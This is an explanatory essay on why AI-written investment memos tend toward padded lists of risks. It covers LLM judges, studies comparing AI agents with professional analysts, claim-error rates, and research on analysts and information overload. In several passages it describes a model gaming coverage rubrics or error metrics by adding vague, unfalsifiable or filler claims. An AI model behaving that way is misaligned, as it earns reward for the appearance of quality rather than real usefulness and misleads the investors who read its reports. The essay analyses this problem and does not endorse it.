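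Adding 18 points to every answer in a group leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, so a judge's leniency alone is not a problem for training. The judge's ranking of the answers does matter, and the typical correlation between two judges' rankings fell from 0.63 in round 1 to 0.30 in round 7, as the presentations improved. (Judges may find it harder to agree on rankings when the documents are more alike.) For a model that already writes decent memos, the choice of judge could therefore decide which habits training reinforces.

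The judges did agree on large differences. All seven that made the comparison scored the finished system's presentations 8.5 to 16.9 points higher than those the same language model wrote directly from a short prompt. But no bankers graded these presentations, so the study can't show whether the people who would use them share the judges' preferences.

### Do judges simply prefer longer answers?

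Early studies found that judges favoured long answers regardless of content, which would be a simple explanation for padding. Recent measurements conflict. Norman and colleagues used one set of instructions for comparing pairs of answers, and correlated the difference in length between the two answers with the judge's choice. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did favour longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for added filler but still rewarded real completeness.

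A preference for length can also affect verdicts on single criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum answer length during training lowered coverage by 2.8 points when the judge related to the training judge graded the answers, but by only 0.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers.

Removing this bias would help, but it wouldn't eliminate memo B's advantage. A judge with no preference for length would still find all eight listed risks in memo B's 4,000 words and only three in memo A.

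## How AI-written reports compare with professional ones

Memo B is invented, and the strongest training experiments come from medicine. Researchers have also studied real financial reports written by commercial AI systems or by analysts using AI tools. Many of these reports cover the expected topics but analyze them less deeply than the best professional research does.

None of the studies isolates the effect of rubric training. Doing so would require comparing memos written from the same sources by two copies of one model, only one of them trained on a coverage rubric. Padding could result from the training reward, the prompt, the software around the model or the ease of collecting material.

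### Four research agents and two research firms

Haque and colleagues picked 25 large American companies at random from three sectors and collected 100 professional reports on them from two research firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. The reports covered two quarters of 2025. Four AI research agents, which search the web and write up what they find, then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters. The agents were 2025 products from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity.

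The researchers tried a short prompt that left each agent to find a standard template, then prompts with a detailed template that OpenAI's o3 model had extracted from each firm's reports. They chose the second approach because it led to more comprehensive reports. Unlike a policy trained on a hidden rubric, these agents could see what to include, so a long table of contents, such as the 12 numbered sections in one agent's report on Apple, partly reflects the request.

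GPT-5 graded all the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The ranges in the table run from the lowest-scoring agent to the highest.

| Reports | Comprehensiveness | Assumptions | Coherence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's analysts | 2.73 | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| Agents with Firm A's template | 2.00–2.09 | 1.45–2.00 | 1.80–2.20 | 2.40–3.00 |
| Firm B's analysts | 2.00 | 1.64 | 1.92 | 2.28 |
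| Agents with Firm B's template | 1.58–1.80 | 1.20–1.80 | 1.20–1.44 | 2.08–2.24 |

Firm A's analysts beat the best agent by 0.73 points on depth and 0.80 on coherence. Firm B's analysts were also well ahead on coherence, but led by only 0.04 on depth. Google's agent had better-supported assumptions than either firm.

The template affected scores about as much as who wrote the report. Every agent scored lower on all four qualities with Firm B's template than with Firm A's, and the depth score of Google's agent fell from 3.00 to 2.12. That drop is bigger than the gap between the same agent and Firm A's analysts. One reason for the lower scores may be that the judge's list of expected sections closely resembles Firm A's template.

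The grading rules also affect the size of the gap. A report could get the top grade for depth only if it put numbers on different scenarios, which professional analysts routinely do. That habit alone could explain much of Firm A's lead. GPT-5's grades agreed well with those of human experts, but that check covered only the agents' reports, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 grades professional ones.

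Unlike a coverage rubric, these rules required the judge to lower the coherence grade by one level if two or more sections "read like bullet dumps", and the comprehensiveness grade by one level if a report repeated a point without adding depth. A report written like memo B would lose marks under both rules if it also repeated itself.

### Complete sections, missing analysis

The agents included nearly every section in the template, yet three of the four averaged 2.00, or "fair", for comprehensiveness. The rules capped a report at that grade if it left out two or more of the key measures for its industry, or if it didn't connect the valuation to the business.

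In one comparison, a professional report on Apple forecasts iPhone unit sales and iPhone revenue. The table in the AI report forecasts total revenue and profit margin, measures that apply to any company. Both reports would meet a criterion that requires a revenue forecast.

The agents' sections also contradicted one another. One report gave a bank's assumed revenue growth as 8% a year, but its table implied 9.9%. Another based its valuation on profit margins of 32% to 34% but forecast margins above 35% for two of the years. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research the sections in parallel and don't check that they agree. If so, part of the problem comes from how developers built the agents, and changing the training reward might not fix it.

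The closest the examples come to comparing two risk sections is a pair of valuations of a company with a large search business. The professional report values the shares at $175 if antitrust action badly damages search revenue and at $266 if the company keeps its dominance. The AI report gives a single target of $210. An investor can use the $175 figure to decide how much to risk on the shares, which isn't possible with a sentence that only names antitrust action as a risk.

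Some professional reports adjust their recommendations for uncertainty. One table recommends buying only when the price is at least 18% below the estimated value for a company with low uncertainty, 28% for medium and 38% for high. For the toolmaker, valued at $115 a share in the earlier example, the highest acceptable prices would be about $94, $83 and $71. If the contract renewal moved the company from medium to high uncertainty, that limit would fall by about $12. The researchers found no similar level of analysis in the AI reports.

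On the first page of its report on Apple, by contrast, the agent says it will monitor "regulatory pressures (App Store policies) and supply chain constraints in China" and then calls the outlook robust. It gives no size or probability for either risk, and nothing else on the page, including the $200 value estimate, depends on them.

Reports with better grades did not always make better predictions. Firm A's revenue forecasts had an average error of 10.6%, against 18.7% for the best agent. But six months later, only 53% of its buy and sell recommendations had the direction right, a lower share than any agent's, while Firm B beat all the agents with 83%. The agents may have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers generated the AI reports afterwards and relied on the prompt to keep out later information. Nearly all the citations met this restriction, but an agent could still have found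 later news in a search without citing it.

### Newer models and a contrary result

The agents in that comparison are now old. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, have been tested on FinanceGym. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent* leaderboard, which measures accuracy on core analyst tasks, Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.4% on October 29, 2026. These scores don't show whether current models' memos have caught up with Firm A's, because a model can answer an analyst's questions correctly and still write a report with no clear argument.

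Some AI models did better than analysts in a small 2025 test described in *Outperformed by AI* (2025), a CFA Institute blog post. Six models analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of three companies, each with the stock that analysts in its region rated most highly. With detailed prompts, some models gave more specific and deeper analyses than the analysts' consensus, and in many cases they found risks that the analysts had missed. Better prompting improved the models' performance by up to 40%.

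This kind of analysis consists of four lists, so it suits a model that is good at finding many relevant points. It can be valuable, especially for a popular stock whose weaknesses analysts have stopped looking for. But it doesn't require the writer to decide which weakness should stop an investor from buying.

### Known facts and later events

FinanceGym, the benchmark from Xiao and colleagues, comes closer to testing that decision because some of its criteria cover events after a cutoff date. The agent receives only the question and that date, and it can search a collection of more than 100 million articles, but only those published by the cutoff.

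The scores below are percentages of the available points for six of the 18 systems in the main comparison. FinanceHarness is the researchers' own system, built around an open model with 27 billion parameters.

| System | Facts before the cutoff | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 50.1 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.5 with search | 47.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 46.8 | 12.8 |
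| FinanceHarness | 45.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-Researcher | 42.2 | 12.0 |
| Tongyi-DR | 39.7 | 10.7 |

Every system did several times better on known facts than on later events. Systems that found more facts were not reliably better at anticipating those events. Opus 4.7 found the most facts but came fifth on later events, and GPT-5.5 came second on facts but near the bottom on events. Across all 18 systems, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.6, but among the nine best at finding facts, the correlation is roughly zero. Nine systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the idea that collecting known facts and anticipating what follows from them are different skills.

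The scoring scale suggests that FinanceHarness's reports left out too many events, rather than listing too much and choosing badly. A bare mention of a later event earns 1 point out of 4, so a report that merely mentioned every event would score 25%. FinanceHarness averaged 11.8%, or 0.47 points per event. Because each mention earns at least 1 point, its reports can have mentioned at most 47% of the events. They therefore missed more than half, and a longer list of possible developments might have raised the score.

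For the toolmaker, the equivalent would be a memo that covers the contract's size and renewal date but not the possibility that the customer will sign up a second supplier. Cutting the other 19 risks would make the memo quicker to read, but it would still leave out the second supplier.

Some later events were probably unforeseeable. The benchmark compares AI systems with one another, so it doesn't measure how many of those events a good analyst would have anticipated. The best total score reported is 44.9%, from FinanceHarness running Claude Opus 5, so even the top system has room to improve. The same software scored 32.4% with the smaller model.

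### How small error rates add up

A long memo also gives its writer more chances to be wrong. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written memos are wrong. Four AI systems each wrote one memo per company per quarter, covering 30 companies over 12 quarters, for a total of 1,440 memos. Each memo had to be 900 to 1,200 words long, excluding a table of figures, and could use only a fixed set of official documents, such as company filings and earnings releases.

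Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents. The documents directly contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of each system's claims, but 36.9% to 41.1% of each system's memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

If each of a memo's $n$ claims has the same independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance that the memo contains at least one error is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

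The memos averaged about 54 claims. If errors fell at random, an error rate of 1.17% would put at least one error in 47% of memos, and a rate of 1.77% would do so in 62%. The real shares are lower, so the errors must cluster, with some memos containing several and more memos containing none than chance would predict. Repeating the calculation with each system's own number of claims shows where the errors cluster.

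| System | Claims per memo | Contradicted claims | Memos affected if errors were independent | Memos actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% |

Most of the clustering comes from Codex. Its affected memos had three errors on average, about twice the average for the other systems. In 132 cases, it wrongly stated that a company had not disclosed a figure. When a memo repeats such a mistake in its summary, table and conclusion, the checker counts it three times.

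For the other systems, the formula is only 3 to 7 percentage points too high, so it gives a fair estimate of how much extra claims raise the chance of an error. At an error rate of 1.2%, a memo with 54 claims has a 48% chance of containing an error. Adding 20 claims raises the chance to 59%, while cutting the memo to 30 claims lowers it to 30%. An error in a useless sentence may not affect the investment, but a reader who doesn't know where the error is has more claims to check.

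This calculation assumes that the added claims are as error-prone as the rest, but the study didn't test that by varying memo length. Codex's results also show that more claims don't always mean more affected memos. The checker makes mistakes too, although human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they examined.

The study also doesn't show that AI memos contain more errors than professional ones, because it included no professional memos. When Haque and colleagues had a language model check Firm A's reports against the web, it marked 4.7% of the claims as errors. Many of those came from rounding or conflicting sources, and the method was different from the study's, so the two error rates can't show which kind of report is more accurate.

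### Eleven things to watch at Home Depot

A Codex memo on the retailer Home Depot, one of those Luo and colleagues print in full, shows how padding can pass a fact-check. Its summary lists 11 "main watchpoints", including gross margin, inventory, cash flow and housing demand. It gives no threshold for any of them and no guidance on what an investor should do if one gets worse. The checker labelled the list as not a factual claim, so the list could not count as an error.

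The first watchpoint is comparable sales, a measure of growth that leaves out effects such as acquisitions and new stores. The memo states three times that the company did not disclose this figure, but the earnings release reports growth of 0.8%. With that figure, the reader could have seen that nearly all of the 14.1% rise in total sales came from something other than comparable sales. The memo was right to watch this measure, but it called its overall view "constructive" without having found the number.

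Statements that can't be wrong also make a system look more accurate, because they count towards the total number of claims. They make up 19% of Codex's claims and 8% to 11% of the other systems'. Leaving them out raises Codex's error rate from 1.77% to 2.18% and the others' to between 1.30% and 1.40%. Training a model to lower the original rate would therefore reward it for adding vague sentences.

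The list is partly due to the prompt, which called for the main watchpoints and several risks but prohibited price targets and unsupported valuation assumptions. With those restrictions, Codex could hardly have shown which risk would change the value of the shares. Still, it listed 11 things to watch without ranking them, despite a 1,200-word limit.

### Human analysts with an AI tool

People also write broader reports when they use AI, even though nobody trains them on a rubric. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) studied what happened after the data company FactSet added an AI tool called Mercury to its platform in December 2023. Analysts could use Mercury to query financial data in plain language and produce charts. The sample contained 46,853 pairs, each matching a report with a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024.

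They compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (F_{\text{after}} - F_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

$F$ is the average for FactSet reports and $O$ is the average for the others. Subtracting the change in $O$ removes trends that affected all analysts, such as the spread of ChatGPT. The researchers also adjusted for differences between analysts and for changes at each company and brokerage.

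By this measure, the number of information sources in FactSet reports rose by 26%, topics by 24% and analytical methods by 21%. The simple averages rose from about 24 topics to 29 and from 8 methods to 10. The number of valuation methods rose by 19%, or about half a method per report. Analysts were also more likely to publish within three days of a company's results.

Their earnings forecasts, however, became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company. The reports also led to less trading, with abnormal volume around publication falling by 21% of the average.

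Accuracy fell mainly among overloaded analysts, who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for two or more companies on the same day. It fell little or not at all among analysts with lighter workloads. The extra material also contained more conflicting information, which would make it harder to combine into one forecast.

To check whether the material itself had become worse, Xue and colleagues trained a simple machine-learning model to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, the companies' past results and recent forecasts. They repeated the test 100 times with different companies and years held back. The model did not become less accurate on the later FactSet reports, even for overloaded analysts. The researchers conclude that the analysts probably had useful information but too little time to weigh it.

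These analysts may have had too many items that mattered, which is a different problem from padding. The researchers also checked for repetition by dividing the number of different words in a report by the total number of words, counting only nouns or other content words. They found no significant change in this ratio or in the reports' readability, which counts against the simple explanation that AI filled the reports with boilerplate.

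The ratio can't detect every kind of padding. "Floods, tariffs, staff turnover and exchange rates could reduce profits" doesn't repeat a single noun, but for most companies an editor could delete the sentence. A list of twenty unrelated risks would score better than three paragraphs about one contract, because the paragraphs would have to keep using the same words. A better test would check whether each added topic changed the forecast or the recommendation.

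Some of the increase in topics and methods reflects longer reports, since the effects shrink when the researchers compare reports of similar length. The researchers couldn't see who used Mercury, so they inferred exposure to it from citations of FactSet. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled over the period, so a change in who cited it may explain part of the results. Reports that cited rival data companies showed no similar changes, which makes a general trend in financial data services a less likely explanation.

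### Weaker articles about more companies

Investors also reacted less to AI-assisted articles than to human-written ones on Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish their own research. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study that used detection software to identify AI-assisted articles among about 76,000 on the site. Trading rose by 15.6% for human articles and 8.0% for AI-assisted ones in the ten minutes after publication, compared with the ten minutes before. AI-assisted articles by people with at least 18 months' experience on the site drew stronger reactions than those by newcomers, so the weaker response was not due to AI use alone.

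But AI also made it easier to write about companies that few people followed. Authors who adopted it published 33.1% more articles than those who did not. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies with coverage on the site rose from about 40% to 47%, and the added coverage increased liquidity, or how easily shares can be traded, by 5% to 6% on the researchers' measure. An investor who has no other research on a small company may gain more from an ordinary AI-assisted article than from a few extra topics in a report on Apple.

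## What experienced analysts and investors value in a report

Professional investors usually have enough facts about a company as large as Apple, but need help working out what those facts mean for the share price. Surveys of analysts, studies of their reports and psychological experiments give some idea of how many points a useful memo should make, though none compares a memo like A with one like B.

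### What a focused thesis contains

Haque and colleagues base their account of a good report partly on Valentine's 2011 handbook for analysts. An analyst gathers information, uses evidence to identify what drives the business, and turns this into forecasts and a valuation. The analysis should produce "differentiated insights", meaning views that could help an investor earn more than the market does. A correct view that every other investor shares is probably already reflected in the price, which is why CFA Institute wants a memo to explain what the market has missed.

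For the toolmaker, the writer can state the disagreement with the market as a number. Suppose that the shares are worth $125 if the big customer renews and $75 if it leaves. If $p$ is the probability of renewal, the value is

$$V = 125p + 75(1-p) = 75 + 50p$$

If we ignore the nine months until the renewal and any extra return that investors want for taking the risk, the market price of $100 implies a 50% chance of renewal, and the memo's estimate of $115 implies 80%. The two values differ because of this one probability, so most of the memo should explain why 80% is closer to the truth.

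The formula also helps the writer decide what to leave out. Each percentage point in the chance of renewal changes the value by $0.50 a share. An exchange-rate risk that lowers the value by 2% reduces it by $2.30 a share, about as much as cutting the chance of renewal from 80% to 75%. Few analysts could say confidently that the right figure is 80% rather than 75%, so another day of research on the contract would probably improve the valuation more than a day on exchange rates.

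The 80% estimate depends on the claim that the customer would need two years to approve another supplier. A good memo gives the evidence for this, such as how long the customer took to approve its last new supplier. When Haque and colleagues graded assumptions, they looked for a stated size and time period, a justification and a test against a range of values, all of which are missing from "The customer will probably renew."

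The memo should also explain what would prove it wrong. If the investor buys only when the value is at least 10% above the price, the value has to be at least $110 and the chance of renewal at least 70%. Suppose the customer began testing a rival's tools 15 months ago. The two-year approval would finish just as the contract ends, and the main argument for renewal would fail. If the memo names this possibility, the investor can check for it and has a reason to sell if it is true. Haque and colleagues include this kind of conditional advice, along with counterarguments, in their definition of analytical depth.

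However, a memo about the wrong two variables can look just as focused as one about the right two, and a reader who sees only those variables may not notice the mistake.

### What analysts use in their own work

The accounting researchers Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp ran two surveys of American analysts. One covered 365 sell-side analysts, who write research for the clients of banks and brokers, and the other covered 344 buy-side analysts, who work for investment firms.

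CFA Institute's *The Competing Incentives and Pressures that Influence Sell-Side Analysts* (2013) lists industry knowledge first among its findings. *The activities of buy-side analysts and the determinants of their stock recommendations* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2016) found that companies' annual and quarterly filings were more useful to buy-side analysts than conference calls or managers' earnings guidance. Fewer than 3% of 344 buy-side analysts considered sell-side recommendations very useful, according to IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014).

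Experienced analysts and investors read the filings themselves and have little use for someone else's verdict. They learn nothing new from a memo that repeats the risks in a company's annual filing. Industry knowledge is more useful if it helps the writer choose among those risks. For example, a writer who knows how long manufacturers take to approve a tool supplier can tell that a toolmaker's contract matters more than exchange rates.

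This is inferred from what analysts use, not from preferences they stated. The buy-side survey covered analysts' activities and pay, the inputs to their recommendations, and their views of company accounts and sell-side research. It can't show whether a portfolio manager would rather read about three risks or 20. Analysts may also work differently from how they say they do, so studies of their published reports are a useful check.

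### What leading analysts put in their reports

For *Information Content of Equity Analyst Reports* (2003), Asquith, Mikhail, Au and their assistants read 1,126 reports in full and recorded what each contained. The reports dated from 1997 to 1999 and came from 56 analysts, all of whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* had ranked among the best in their industries.

| Content | Share of reports |
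|---|---|
| Forecast of this year's earnings per share | 99.1% |
| Some argument for the recommendation | 97% |
| Price target | 72.6% |
| Forecast income statement | 28.5% |
| Forecast cash flow statement | 17.1% |
| Figures for separate business segments | 10.0% |
| Forecast balance sheet | 5.1% |

Even these top-ranked analysts left out most of what a full template would contain, so many of their reports would score low on a rubric with a criterion for each item. But about two-thirds of the reports repeated an earlier recommendation, and their readers could look up the older research. Analysts included a forecast income statement in 46.6% of upgrades and 20.1% of the reports that repeated a recommendation. A memo on a company that is new to the reader needs to cover more than these repeat reports did.

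The analysts also used few valuation methods. Nearly all (99.1%) used a multiple of earnings, 25.1% used a multiple of assets, 12.8% used discounted cash flow and fewer than 3.5% used anything else. That is about 1.4 kinds of method per report, closer to memo A's two than to memo B's five.

Asquith and colleagues found that the choice of valuation method was unrelated to how often the share price reached the analyst's target or how the market reacted to the report. They counted a target as accurate if the price reached it at any time in the next 12 months, which happened for 54% of targets. They didn't test whether using several methods works better than using one, so the result doesn't contradict CFA Institute's advice to check one valuation with another. It suggests that a rubric has little reason to reward a particular method.

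### How share prices responded to the arguments

Asquith and colleagues also measured how far each share price moved, relative to the market, in the five days around a report's publication. Changes in the earnings forecast, the recommendation and the price target explained 22% of the variation in these returns. Adding the strength of the analyst's arguments and a measure of business ties between the bank and the company raised this figure to 25%, though the ties had no detectable effect. With the arguments included, an upgrade no longer had a detectable effect by itself.

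About half of the reports came out within four days of other company news, such as an earnings announcement. For those reports, only the arguments and the change in price target were clearly related to returns. The researchers conclude that part of an analyst's job is to interpret news that investors already have. This fits the buy-side analysts' preference for reading the filings themselves.

The study measures the strength of an analyst's argument by counting positive and negative remarks, so it doesn't prove that investors reward a strong argument. The researchers chose 14 topics, including revenue growth, competition, management and risk. They added a point for each topic on which the analyst made a positive remark and subtracted one for each negative remark. One extra net positive remark was associated with a return about one percentage point higher.

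This measure scores both "our largest customer may leave" and "competition is increasing" as −1, so it has the same weakness as a coverage rubric. Asquith and colleagues considered scoring how strongly analysts worded their remarks but decided a simple count would be more objective.

Their results therefore don't show that one good argument is better than five weak ones. The results are also correlations. A company in trouble gives an analyst more bad things to write about, and its shares may fall because of the trouble rather than the number of remarks.

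Some of the detailed results count against treating all points as equal, because investors clearly didn't respond equally to every type of remark. When the researchers tested the 28 types separately (a positive and a negative type for each topic), only nine had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce about three. Other types may have had effects too small or too rare to detect.

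Negative remarks also had almost three times the effect of positive ones, 2.1 percentage points compared with 0.7. Investors seem to look hardest at the arguments when the news is bad. In reports that weren't published close to other news, each additional net positive remark was associated with a return 2.6 points higher for downgrades and 0.8 points higher for repeated recommendations. For upgrades, the relationship was weakly negative.

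In an experiment that Asquith and colleagues describe, Hirst, Koonce and Simko (1995) gave potential investors a favourable or unfavourable report with either strong or weak arguments. The strength of the arguments affected investors' judgements when the report was unfavourable. Because the experiment varied the arguments deliberately, it is better evidence that their quality matters, and it suggests that quality matters most in the part of a memo about what could go wrong.

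### More information, more confidence

Extra material might still help readers if they could use it well. In 1973, the psychologist Paul Slovic told a meeting of financial researchers about a study of horse-race handicappers, people who predict race results. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reproduces the relevant part of his talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*.

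Eight experts looked at a list of 88 variables about horses' past performances, and each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want to know before a race. They then predicted races with each set. On average they were as accurate with five variables as with 40, but all eight became more confident as the number rose.

With more information, the handicappers also became less consistent, changing their rankings more often when they judged the same race a second time. An investor with the same problem might value the toolmaker at $115 on Monday and $105 on Thursday after reading the same memo, and so buy on one day but not the other.

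The study is relevant to padding because each expert chose his own variables. The last 35 he added were the ones he considered less important, much like the lower half of a list of risks. But the study was small, and individual results differed from the average. With more information, three experts became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. The handicappers also had to combine the variables in their heads, whereas an analyst can use a spreadsheet. Slovic expected the results to apply wherever skilled people use judgement to combine large amounts of numerical information, and he named investment analysis as a similar activity.

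Later research supports the finding about confidence more clearly than the one about accuracy. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one of them, experts on college football predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. If so, extra information can improve a judgement and still leave the person overconfident.

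Some information can make predictions worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who bet real money in an experiment earned less when they knew the teams' names, yet still believed the names helped them. Investors may have the same trouble with a famous company, because its name brings to mind a lot that is irrelevant to next year's profits.

Some evidence also favours gathering more information. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* found that actively open-minded people tended to gather more before making a forecast, and that those who gathered more made better forecasts. This is a correlation, and the researchers expect an advantage only if the information helps predict the outcome.

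The two sets of results are compatible because a forecaster who gathers information decides what to look for and when to stop, while the reader of a memo gets whatever the writer included. This difference supports using a long list for screening and a short one in the final memo. The overloaded analysts in the FactSet study seem to have had trouble narrowing down their material.

### When weak evidence waters down strong evidence

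An irrelevant item wastes the reader's time and might also weaken the effect of the relevant ones. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) reported that people made less extreme predictions about a person when given useless details along with useful ones. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

Probability theory shows why it is a mistake. The odds of an event after seeing some evidence are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the event will happen})}{P(\text{evidence if it will not})}$$

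Suppose an investor starts with even odds that the toolmaker's customer will leave, then learns that the customer is testing a rival's tools. If such testing is three times as likely when a customer is about to leave as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The investor then reads that the toolmaker moved its head office last year. The move is equally likely whether or not the customer is about to leave, so the last term in the formula is 1 and the probability should stay at 75%.

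A reader who averages the two pieces of evidence will reach a lower probability. The geometric mean of 3 and 1 is about 1.7, which gives 63%. In the earlier valuation formula, a 75% chance of losing the customer makes the shares worth $87.50, low enough that the investor would sell at a market price of $100. At 63% they are worth about $93, so one useless sentence would change the decision from selling to holding.

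Real readers may not average this way, and psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, suggest that useless details matter because they make a person seem more or less typical of a category. A detail that fits the stereotype can remove the effect or even strengthen the prediction. A useless fact about the toolmaker could make the warning more convincing if it reminded the reader of other suppliers that had lost their main customer.

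*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also questions the usual explanation. The study used simple perceptual stimuli and asked people to estimate the ratio in the formula directly, which let the researchers check each judgement itself, not just whether it went up or down.

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* gives the explanation that applies most directly to investment memos, which is that people normally assume whatever someone tells them is relevant. In the experiment, positive or negative information about a product affected participants' opinions less when the researchers added useless information. An investor reasonably assumes that an analyst who mentions floods considers them important. Padding a list of risks abuses that trust even if every item is true.

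These experiments dealt with descriptions of people, products and simple stimuli, so it is unknown how much memo B's 19 other risks would weaken its warning about the contract. They might weaken it mainly because the reader stops reading before number 14.

### Who needs the full list

Some readers have good reasons to want all 20 risks. An investment committee, the group that approves a fund's larger purchases, has to consider what the memo's author may have missed. A short memo makes this harder because members can't tell whether the author considered flood risk and dismissed it or never thought of it.

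A premortem is one way to look for omissions. Before the fund buys, everyone imagines that the investment has failed and writes down possible reasons. Suppose that each of five people has an independent 20% chance of thinking of a fatal problem. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$$

One person alone would have a 20% chance. If the five talk first and everyone follows the first speaker, the group's chance falls back towards 20%, so they should write their lists separately.

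Long lists can also reveal risks that are small individually but large together. In the toolmaker's valuation, uncertainty about the contract has a standard deviation of $20 a share. Suppose each of the other 19 risks has a standard deviation of $1. If they are independent, their combined standard deviation is only about $4.40, and the contract accounts for 95% of the total variance. But if a recession would make all 19 happen together, their combined standard deviation is $19, almost as large as the contract's.

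Compliance staff, by contrast, check that a memo meets the firm's legal duties and that someone can defend it later if a client or regulator complains. When American brokers publish research, those duties include FINRA's requirement to present the risks to a price target fairly. A missing risk is a problem for compliance staff even if it would not have changed the recommendation.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked experienced analysts and investors what they want from AI-written research. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) is the nearest substitute. It is one investment banker's scheme for rating AI drafts from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including completing every required step, avoiding unsupported claims and padding, and being useful for a decision. Ahuja also wants an expert to be able to verify a draft in minutes instead of hours, which is a practical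 reason for a shorter memo.

The weights depend on the job. For drafting documents such as memos, usefulness counts for 20% of the score and completeness for 10%. For comparing companies or deals, the two weights are swapped. Suppose memo A gets 3 for completeness and 5 for usefulness, memo B gets 5 and 2, and they tie on everything else. Memo A wins by 0.4 points with the drafting weights, but memo B wins by 0.1 with the comparison weights.

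Ahuja points out that the weights come from practitioners' experience and not from data. The rule against padding may not apply to memo B either, because it mainly concerns text the sources don't support, and 20 true risks could all have good sources. When Ahuja had AI judges score four models on five banking tasks, the models differed most on usefulness. On one task, a company profile, the best and worst models were 4 points apart. This shows that usefulness can separate drafts, but because the judges were also models, it doesn't show whether bankers would rank the drafts the same way.

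### A short argument with a separate risk register

A fund can meet both needs by splitting the document. The analyst makes the argument in a memo of a few pages and lists every risk they considered in a table, called a risk register, at the back or in a separate file. Each entry gives the risk's estimated damage and likelihood, the date it was last checked, and the reason for leaving it out of the main text.

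The writer then needs a rule for where to put each risk. The toolmaker, valued at $115, stops being a buy if that value falls by more than $5, so any risk that could cause such a fall deserves attention. The probability of the risk matters too, as the following invented entries show.

| Risk | Loss per share if it happens | Chance | Average cost | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big customer leaves | $50 | 20% | $10.00 | Argument |
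| Recession causes many small losses at once | $15 | 10% | $1.50 | Argument |
| Stronger dollar | $2 | 30% | $0.60 | Register |
| Flood at the main plant | $40 | 0.5% | $0.20 | Register, with a note in the argument |

The flood is harder to place because it could change an investor's decision, even though it costs only 20 cents a share on average. For most investors, it is enough to state the chance and size of the loss within the argument. An investor with most of their portfolio in the toolmaker would need more, because a rare loss of that size could ruin them.

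The split also helps with readers' assumption that everything in a memo must be relevant, because they can see from a heading such as "Checked and found minor" how much weight to give the items below it. The committee can still look for gaps, and the compliance officer has a record. In research for a broker's clients, though, the published report has to include the risks to a price target, so they can't be moved to a private register.

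If nobody reads the risk register, an analyst or a model can pad it with risks that apply to every company, and an important entry may go unnoticed. Asking for an estimate and a date for each risk makes padding less tempting, though a model can easily invent plausible numbers. Someone other than the memo's author should therefore review the register before the fund buys and consider whether any entry, or any group of entries with a common cause, belongs in the memo's main argument.

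A fund could test this arrangement on its own staff. It could give half the staff memo B and the other half a short memo with the same 20 risks in a register, then ask each person to value the shares and name the risk most likely to change that value. By leaving one serious risk out of both versions, the fund could also test whether the shorter memo makes people less likely to notice an omission.

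## What company filings show about long risk lists

Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required American companies to include a section on risks, called Item 1A, in their annual reports. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled that he and his fellow commissioners expected two or three pages on the risks that most worried managers. Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, found that these sections now average 14.3 pages and 32 risks at large companies.

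These companies' lawyers face incentives similar to those a scoring rubric creates. Leaving out a risk can be expensive, while including one that doesn't matter costs almost nothing.

### Why companies list so much

When a company's share price falls, investors may sue, claiming it misled them. American law protects a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany it. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risks in Item 1A may count as such statements, so each risk a company lists could help it defend itself in court.

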